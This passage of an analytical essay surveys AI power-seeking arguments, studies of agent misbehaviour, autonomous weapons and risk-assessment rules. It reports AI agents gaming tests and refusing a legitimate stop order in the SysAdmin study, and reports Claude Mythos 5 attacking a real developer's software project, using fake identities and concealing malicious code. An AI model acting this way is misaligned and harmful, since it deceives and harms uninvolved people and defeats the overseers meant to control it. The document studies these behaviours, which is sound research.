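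Pseudo-agents lie on a spectrum. Grace puts a thermostat at one end, then a thermostat that also controls the windows, and, far along, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Omohundro's argument plainly applies to this last system but not to the thermostat.

Grace thinks very useful systems might stay near the thermostat end of the range. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably produce a tidy house without looking for unusual ways to do so, and nothing in it would make it pursue tidiness more single-mindedly.

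Even a system that tries to make itself more consistent may fail. Imagine one that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences still form a cycle.

She also doubts that buyers would want the extreme kind of agent, since employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unexpected ways. She seems right about what buyers would choose if they could see the whole range of agents. In practice, though, they pay for agents that finish difficult jobs without help, and an agent that can get around obstacles on its own finishes more of them.

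The argument also depends on the agent's goal and abilities. The goal must be large enough that more resources would keep helping, and the system must seek and use those resources even when the results are extreme. It must represent itself as part of the world to account for the possibility that someone will turn it off. It must also choose between long plans by comparing their outcomes, including effects that are distant in time and place, then stick to the plan it judges best and revise it when things change.

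A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A satellite navigation system chooses routes partly by their outcomes, such as avoiding traffic jams, but it has almost none of the other abilities. A physics model might contain a great deal of information about the world but no representation of itself. Whether an agent seeks power also depends on its goal, since a highly capable agent whose goal was to remain under human direction might never do so.

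Training tasks are short, but a machine could still develop goals that extend far beyond them, though nobody knows how likely this is. Human goals have changed in a similar way. Evolution never selected for caring about events several centuries away, yet some people now devote their lives to them.

### SysAdmin's search for power-seeking

Azarm and colleagues looked for Omohundro's tendencies in seven models, none of them newer than early 2026. Each model worked as the administrator of a sealed-off computer and had to do ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. They define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For example, one kind of task was to create an account that could only read the computer's logs, and a model that also gave itself unlimited access while doing this would count as seeking power.

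They varied whether a model read that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether it read that people would review its work for shortcuts. The combinations made four conditions. Each of the seven models did ten runs of ten tasks in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

Another language model judged the records and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction, the rate for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of Gemini's rate came from starting tasks that nobody had assigned yet and guessing what they required, which Azarm and colleagues regard as hallucination more than strategy.

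If models seek power to protect themselves, the threat of termination should make them do it more. The judge flagged 2% of tasks (14) when there was neither a threat nor a warning, and 1% (7) when there was only a threat. This difference is too small to show that threats reduce power-seeking, but these results give no sign that threats increase it.

The low rates are reassuring about these models in this kind of work, but they are a weak test of Omohundro's argument. Each task was short and achievable without extra power, so an agent had little to gain by seeking any. Azarm and colleagues suggest that tasks lasting days or weeks might give different results. They also checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed. If the judge was wrong about even 1% of those 2,749, there were about 27 more cases.

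The researchers also instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain extra privileges and persist when told to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This shows that the judge can detect open power-seeking, but not that it would detect a subtle case. It also shows that a written instruction can completely override any training against such behaviour.

Gaming the tests was more pronounced than power-seeking, especially in the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 completed 57% of its tasks with neither message and 75% with both, but it also gamed the tests most when given both, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from cheating. Grok 4 Fast hardly cheated. It gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, never opened the test files, and completed at most 43% of its tasks. Azarm and colleagues conclude that gaming requires ability, pressure to succeed and persistence. Developers are working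 to increase at least two of these.

Some models also refused a legitimate order to stop. Partway through a run, the researchers sent a security alert with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts. Its stated reason was that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user message, so an impostor might have sent it. The behavior resembles the resistance to interference that Omohundro predicted, but the stated reason is different from his. Suspicion of such messages is sensible in a system that strangers may try to trick, but here it meant that a person with the correct code often could not stop the model.

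### What Mythos 5 did to a real software project

In late July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models could attack simulated networks. Each agent had to obtain a protected piece of data, a task known as a "capture the flag" challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had left internet access on, partly so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking.

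In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 began the worst run with permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched there for related projects. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

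Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code to this project. This is called a supply-chain attack, because it reaches victims through software they already trust. It then created fake identities and used them to press the developer to accept the change. When an outside programmer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried to add it again. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

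The developer never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it also wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. A firm that tests its agents one at a time could miss behaviour that they pick up from one another.

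Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The company considered the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index, though this time the model tried permitted methods first.

The test conditions explain some of this behaviour. Some runs had faulty instructions that prohibited the only intended route, which made the task seem impossible. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with such instructions, the agent tried the forbidden route anyway. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks lead models to use more "creative" and more transgressive methods. However, some agents went beyond the task even with correct instructions.

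### The replays

AISI then tried to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5. When a long task fills up a model's working memory, the model writes itself a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with all responses supplied by a simulator that had no internet access, so the model's actions could not affect anyone.

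Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, no matter how much information about the victim the researchers added, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. This partly supports the view that machines do what they are told, but an instruction that fails 12% of the time is a poor safeguard against an attack on a stranger.

The model's answers did not match its behaviour. With about four additions in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that it would do harm. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour. Even so, asking a model whether an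 action is wrong is evidently not a reliable way to find out whether it will take that action.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to a question about this, it cited a project file of notes for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the developer was an AI, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification and found that every one favoured continuing the task. Less capable Anthropic models made these errors less often, so lack of ability does not explain them.

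Anthropic found four other incidents in its own records. In these, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Those models had much better reason to think their targets were simulated than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. The models would then have learned a habit of reasoning rather than a habit of taking any particular action. The researchers admit that their evidence is indirect, because they do not know the details of the training.

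To see how common such attacks are, they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge named a target that was within scope and began with a summary of failed attempts. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside that scope.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
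| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back when an attack looks too difficult may attack when one looks easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real.

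Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that these models were cautious because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models considered it far more often.

### What people had asked for

The Mythos 5 case mixes things that people requested with things that they didn't.

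| Part of the behaviour | Had anyone asked for it? |
|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network to obtain the data | Yes |
| Using the internet | AISI allowed it |
| Choosing a real software project as a target | No; it was outside the scope of the test |
| Inventing identities and deceiving a developer | No, though no instruction specifically ruled out such deception |
| Carrying on after somebody exposed the code | No |
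| Trying an off-limits route, in other runs | No; the instructions forbade it, in some cases by mistake |

People gave Mythos 5 its goal, but it worked out most of the means itself. Samuel could call the deception a subsidiary intention of the people who set the challenge. But he thought such intentions followed from rules that the programmer had also written, and nobody at AISI or Anthropic had written a rule for deceiving software developers.

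The incident fits only part of Omohundro's argument. Mythos 5 acquired accounts and tried to get around people who were blocking it, as he would have predicted, but only to get the data it was seeking. UK AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its sealed environment or attack the institute's own systems. An agent with a general drive to acquire resources might have tried both.

It also counts against Grace's more reassuring possibility. Grace wrote that one should not expect a weak pseudo-agent "to find new and strange routes" to its outcome, and the route from a simulated network through a stranger's software project is strange. Mythos 5 therefore appears to fall between the house-tidying robot and the mining empire on her spectrum, far from both. Her objection and Omohundro's argument both give the least guidance in this middle region.

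### Lessons from chimpanzees

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported remarkable results. Washoe, the best known chimpanzee, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people took this for an invented word, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied recordings and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

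*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) finds the same mistakes in research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It argues that researchers too readily attribute human traits to models, rely too heavily on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Prompts can mislead as Nim's teachers did. If researchers tell a model that only its goal matters, and then let it discover that someone plans to turn it off, they have practically scripted what it does next.

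*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls earlier experiments in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and adds case studies of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such cases show that a model can behave this way, but they do not show how often it would do so in ordinary use, or that it has any lasting wish to survive.

SysAdmin's main result holds up well by Summerfield and colleagues' standard, because it rests on 2,800 tasks and includes a condition without threats or warnings. The paper's interpretation is sometimes looser. Azarm and colleagues liken reprogramming an advanced agent to killing off whatever purpose it had, which is the kind of language the chimpanzee comparison gives reason to avoid. They also report "self-preservation" in Opus 4.6, which had a pass rate of 69% and went back to repair failed tasks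 just after the researchers told it that it needed 70%. An agent with no concern for its survival could do the same, much as a student might recheck an exam paper after learning the pass mark.

AISI's original incident was an anecdote, but an unusually good one, because nobody had designed the situation to tempt the model into deceiving people. The replays turned it into an experiment by changing what the model knew and counting what it did next. Järviniemi and colleagues tie "motivated reasoning", a description of human thinking, to measurable patterns in the errors, which all went in the same direction and were fewer in less capable models. A weakness is that they rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour. Claude Opus 5 also classified the results, including its own.

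None of these studies can show which of the four sources produced an unrequested action. To distinguish a learned habit from a goal worked out during the task, researchers would need to know whether similar actions were rewarded in training, and only the developers have the records that would show this.

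## What weapons that select their own targets show

When a language-model agent does something nobody requested, it can be hard to tell where the action came from. The source of a weapon's objective is clearer, because an armed force asked for it, engineers built it in, and somebody switched the weapon on. Autonomous weapons are therefore poor evidence on whether machines acquire goals that nobody gave them, but good evidence on how little intelligence a machine needs to kill. Searle granted that a robot without a mind could kill everyone its programmer wanted dead. Real weapons have also killed people nobody wanted dead, including people on the side using them.

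### Two definitions

The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets the US military's rules for designing, testing and using such weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where engaging a target means using force against it. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can fire without further input. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

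The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also explains that, after activation, the weapon's sensors measure something in its surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or sound. The weapon applies force when the measurements fit a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the shape and speed of a certain kind of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore cannot know exactly who or what it will hit, or when and where.

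Both definitions depend on who selects the target, and neither refers to intelligence, understanding or learning. The ICRC adds that autonomous weapons can be crude and need not use AI. It counts landmines among them, because a mine explodes when it senses a person or vehicle, without anyone deciding at that moment that it should. But a mine is not goal-directed, because it only waits and cannot adjust what it does. The homing torpedo is goal-directed, but it is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition if the crew has selected the ship. "Autonomous weapon" is therefore a category based on human control, and we can infer very little from it about how sophisticated the machine is.

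Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives several examples of how the US categories apply. The table applies both definitions to these examples and to two from the ICRC.

| Weapon or tool | Who or what selects the target | US category | Autonomous for the ICRC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that attacks radars | The drone, when it detects a radar | Arguably autonomous | Yes |
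| Close-range gun that defends a ship against missiles | The gun, while an operator watches and can cancel | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Early Switchblade 600, a US attack drone | An operator; the drone keeps pursuing the target if it loses its data link | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Altius, a drone from the company Anduril | The drone finds the target, but an operator decides whether to attack | Semi-autonomous as used | No, as used |
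| Software that suggests targets to a headquarters | Officers | Unclear | No |

Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because people choose to let it act alone. In a threat model, then, whether a weapon is autonomous now is weak evidence of whether it will be next year. An army that already owns such drones might need only new orders or a software change to let them attack without an operator's approval.

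The US category of a "specific target group" is also vague. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area and attack the tanks one by one, a person selected the group, but the drones determined which tanks belonged to it. The directive does not make clear whether this still counts as semi-autonomous.

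In a 2026 memorandum on accelerating the military use of AI, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports guidance on a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

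### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

A general asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the shootings, and Hawley (2007) describes that study in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Both times, it mistook a crewed friendly aircraft for an uncrewed weapon that would strike within moments.

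Soldiers were operating the batteries, but their role had changed over the system's 25 years. Patriot began with largely manual control, and as engineers automated more of the work, crews became supervisors of a machine that did most things by itself. Designers and testers had not paid much attention to the tasks left to the crew, or to whether people could do them. Hawley describes the attitude in Patriot units as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

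This trust had little basis. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the developers had not fully corrected the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. The developers kept looking for technical remedies, including more artificial intelligence, while crews practised fixed drills and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of engagements had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

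The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, identified three main shortfalls. The electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and command posts, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

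These numbers show how a rare error could have such bad results. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine hit missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. But measured against 41,000 sorties, the error rate is only about one in 20,500. The table shows what a system with this lower error rate would do in two different wars if it also recognised every enemy missile.

| | War with few missiles | War with many missiles |
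|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Friendly aircraft that the system shoots down | 2 | 2 |
| Enemy missiles that it shoots down | 9 | 900 |
| Share of its shots that hit friends | 18% | 0.2% |

The software is the same in both columns and shoots down the same number of friendly aircraft. A commander in the second war would see a system that was almost always right and would have good reason to trust it. A test made up mostly of missiles would be misleading in the same way. The Defense Science Board made the related point that, with about 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of possible encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft, and so millions of chances for error.

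The board recommended better identification equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control for the operators. Hawley quotes its further recommendation that crews train on confusing scenarios with surprises. None of these remedies required a more intelligent machine. The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", since none of the nine missiles did any damage. The system was very good at the job it was designed for, but it endangered aircraft that resembled missiles.

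In a third incident in the same campaign, a US pilot made a similar mistake and fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. The pilot had the understanding and good sense that the Patriot lacked, but still misidentified the target. Human judgement doesn't guarantee a correct identification, especially when people believe they are about to be shot at.

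### What happened in Libya

A 2021 UN report on the civil war in Libya is the usual source for the claim that an autonomous weapon has already hunted people. It describes the Libyan government's use of drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, the report's most important detail was that the drones attacked without a data connection to their operators, which led some analysts to conclude that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

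The missing data connection does not show whether the drone selected its own target. An operator may select a target and then lose contact, leaving the drone to finish the attack, as the early Switchblade 600 could. Or the operator may send a drone into an area to attack whatever fits a profile. The ICRC would call only the second case autonomous, but an observer on the ground would see the same thing in both. Only the orders, the drone's settings or the testimony of the people who launched it would distinguish them.

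The report did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had selected its own target. The case is therefore weak evidence that a machine chose whom to kill, though it is good evidence that armed groups had drones with some ability to attack without an operator's control by 2020. Concern about autonomous weapons does not depend on this case being the first, since Harpy could already find and attack radars in the early 1990s, and landmines are far older.

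### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to automate the end of a drone's flight. Jamming the radio link can make a remotely piloted drone useless, but it does not stop a drone that can steer itself over the last stretch.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack by small drones on airfields deep inside Russia, combined human selection with this kind of automation. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could correct their flight paths after losing the radio signal, use cameras and software to identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact without a command. Just Security treats this as semi-autonomous because people selected the groups. But if a drone decides which of several targets to hit first, it does part of the selecting.

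The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, may go further. It is a loitering munition, a drone that stays in the air until it finds a target and destroys itself attacking it. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. The account comes from Russia's enemy, which had reason to stress the danger but also to find out how the drone worked. As with the Altius, even an accurate account of what the V2U can do would not establish how often its users let it do so.

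This distinction also makes it hard to count how many people have died because a machine selected them. A crater looks the same whether a pilot steered the drone to the end, the drone followed a target the pilot had picked, or the drone picked the target itself. Counting the drones with automatic guidance would therefore help very little.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war on Iran

Just Security uses the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 to illustrate how AI now automates or advises on steps before and after anyone aims a weapon. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such software because people still make the decision. The harm can still be as great as with a weapon that selects its own targets, and greater if the software helps people decide much faster.

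Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Even at that rate, people may have had time to check the targets. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war began.

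One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The accounts of its cause differ:

- Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, warnings that people ignored, and too much reliance on AI.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role Claude had in that strike, if any.
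- The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

These accounts could all be true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, software could have worked as intended and passed on the mistake, and an officer could have made the final decision with no practical way to notice it. To establish what part AI played, investigators would need to know who or what proposed the target, how old the information was, who saw the warnings, and how long the person who approved the strike spent reviewing it.

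### What determines how many people die

Patriot and Minab both raise the question of whether a more discriminating system would kill fewer people by mistake. For a single attack it probably would. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and a weapon that could would be safer for the child. But the total also depends on how many attacks there are and how many of the mistakes people catch:

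mistaken attacks = N × e × (1 − c)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- N is the number of attacks that the system proposes or prepares.
- e is the share of them in which the target is wrong.
- c is the share of those errors that people notice in time.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare a crude, carefully checked system with a better one that people use quickly and on a large scale.

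| | Crude system, slow checks | Better system, fast checks |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed attacks (N) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wrong targets (e) | 10% | 1% |
| Errors that people catch (c) | 90% | 50% |
| Mistaken attacks | 1 | 50 |

The better system identifies targets ten times as reliably, yet its users make 50 times as many mistaken attacks. Its supporters could truthfully say that it halves the rate of mistaken attacks, from 1 per 100 proposals to 0.5. People also tend to use a reliable system more often and check it less, as the Patriot crews did, although Patriot was less reliable than they believed.

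The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) observes that people who promote new military technology often call it more precise and humane, but that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have not been better for civilians. This fits the calculation but doesn't isolate the effect of the technology, because civilian deaths also depend on where the fighting takes place, how much civilian harm commanders will accept, and whether they want to spare civilians at all. If an army wants to kill members of a particular group, weapons that are better at telling people apart would help it do so more efficiently.

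The ICRC's legal argument explains why some targets are much harder for these weapons to select lawfully than others. A warship is a military target by its nature, and a profile can describe one fairly well. A house becomes a military target only if soldiers use it for a military purpose, and may stop being one when they leave. A person's status can change even faster, as when a soldier surrenders. The law requires attackers to take account of such changes. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will strike, so the ICRC reasons that a commander must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. A commander can do this for a gun that fires at missiles over the open sea for ten minutes, but hardly for a drone that searches a town all afternoon.

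Lack of understanding makes a weapon that selects its own targets more dangerous, because one that only matches target profiles may fire at someone whom any attentive soldier would recognise as surrendering.

### Which views these weapons support

The evidence partly supports the view that a machine without a mind is no threat of its own. People built every one of these weapons, decided where to use them and switched them on, and none of the weapons acquired a new goal. But neither the Patriot crews nor the engineers wanted to kill allied airmen. Watching for people with bad intentions would not have saved the airmen, though better procedures might have. The view is therefore more useful for assigning responsibility than for predicting harm.

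The Patriot case also supports Hibbard's claim that danger comes from behaviour, not consciousness. These cases give almost no support to the stronger argument from capability, that a very able system may find harmful methods nobody foresaw. Patriot misclassified two aircraft, which is a failure of ability, and no weapon described here found a new way to achieve its objective. The Mythos 5 incident is much better evidence for that argument, though the agent had no weapon and no one was hurt.

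These cases best support the view that access matters most. Patriot's classification errors were deadly because the system was armed with missiles, just as a faulty function at Knight Capital was ruinous because the firm had connected it to the market. The landmine is an even clearer example, because it can do almost nothing except explode when triggered, yet it can kill anyone who comes near.

Landmines also cause harm without agency or intelligence. A mine changes its state when someone steps on it, so it meets Floridi and Sanders's criterion of interactivity, but it cannot act without a stimulus or revise its own rules. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, it is a better example of agency without intelligence, because it seeks out its targets instead of waiting for them and presumably understands nothing about the war.

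None of this shows that such weapons could cause a global catastrophe. A Patriot battery stops firing when its launchers are empty, and a loitering munition destroys itself with its first target. Neither can copy itself, as the ILOVEYOU worm did, or resupply itself. People have to manufacture these weapons, move them to the front and activate them, and the side using them can usually stop. Killing on a global scale would require states to build self-targeting weapons in enormous numbers or let software decide when to launch nuclear missiles. The number of weapons or the size of the warheads would then determine the scale of the disaster.

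Autonomous weapons could also cause harm less directly, by starting a war between major powers. The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of these weapons, and a machine's mistake could trigger it if the victims belonged to a hostile country. The Patriot shootings do not test this, because Britain and the US Navy were on the same side as the batteries and had good reason to believe the shootings were accidents. A government that had just lost an aircraft to an enemy's machine might be much less willing to believe it was an accident.

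### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Pressure for new rules grew in 2026. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed a joint call for binding rules (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

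The CCW's members then met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The CCW decides by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block negotiations. The members instead gave an expert group until the end of 2028, starting in 2027, to work out an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. They will decide later whether it will be binding.

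Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the outcome a process that lets Russia or the United States veto binding rules later. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

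The vote of 163 countries overstates the support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Jurist reports that Russia considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. A majority of the governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets.

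The two sides also use different words for the human role. The ICRC wants "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense requires designs that let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Just Security notes that the US mission to the UN defended the vagueness of this phrase in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. That is partly reasonable, since people have no time to deliberate when a gun must stop an incoming missile within seconds. But a weapon might formally meet the requirement while its operators exercise very little judgement. The Patriot crews of 2003 were supposed to supervise the system, but their units had taught them to trust it without question.

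The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require a person who can intervene and switch them off. These are mostly limits on access. Better software would not make them obsolete, because they do not depend on how intelligent the weapon is.

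The proposed limits would not prevent every accident. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had crews and were assigned to shoot at missiles, so they already came close to meeting several of the limits. They killed allied airmen, not civilians, and working identification equipment and better training, which the Defense Science Board later called for, might have saved them. The limits would do more for people in places like the town that a drone searches all afternoon, where a target profile is least reliable and most of the people who might match it are not soldiers.

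## How risk assessments measure capability, propensity and access

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons without mentioning intelligence, and lawmakers have defined AI in much the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows it closely. Both define an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems may differ in how autonomous they are and in whether they keep adapting once in use.

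This definition doesn't require understanding, consciousness or desires. The Act's preamble uses "infers" to mean turning input into output and deriving a model from data. The definition settles which rules apply to a system but is little help in judging how dangerous the system is. Knight Capital's router lost more than $460 million in a morning, but it probably wouldn't count as AI because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote in full. A drone that has learned to recognise vehicles probably would count, but the Act would exempt it if it served exclusively military purposes.

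The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computing is only a rough measure of capability, so developers of these models must also assess the risks directly.

### Three questions about a model

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet those duties, names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code traces these risks to a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its "affordances", which include its access and the setting it runs in.

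| Source of risk | Question | Examples from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What can the model do? | Hacking, long-term planning, copying itself, evading human oversight |
| Propensities | What does it tend to do? | Disregarding the law, seeking power, colluding with other models |
| Affordances | What does its setting let it do? | Access to tools and infrastructure, number of users, amount of human oversight |

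Capability, propensity and access roughly correspond to the means, motive and opportunity that a detective looks for, except that a propensity need not involve a motive. A model that habitually deletes tests has a propensity to delete them, whether or not it has a motive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treats loss of control similarly, classing it as a malfunction alongside ordinary unreliability. Some of the capabilities that assessors connect with it, such as deception and "situational awareness", have names that suggest a mind, but assessors test for them through behaviour. A model has situational awareness if it can work out facts about itself and its surroundings, such as whether it is being tested.

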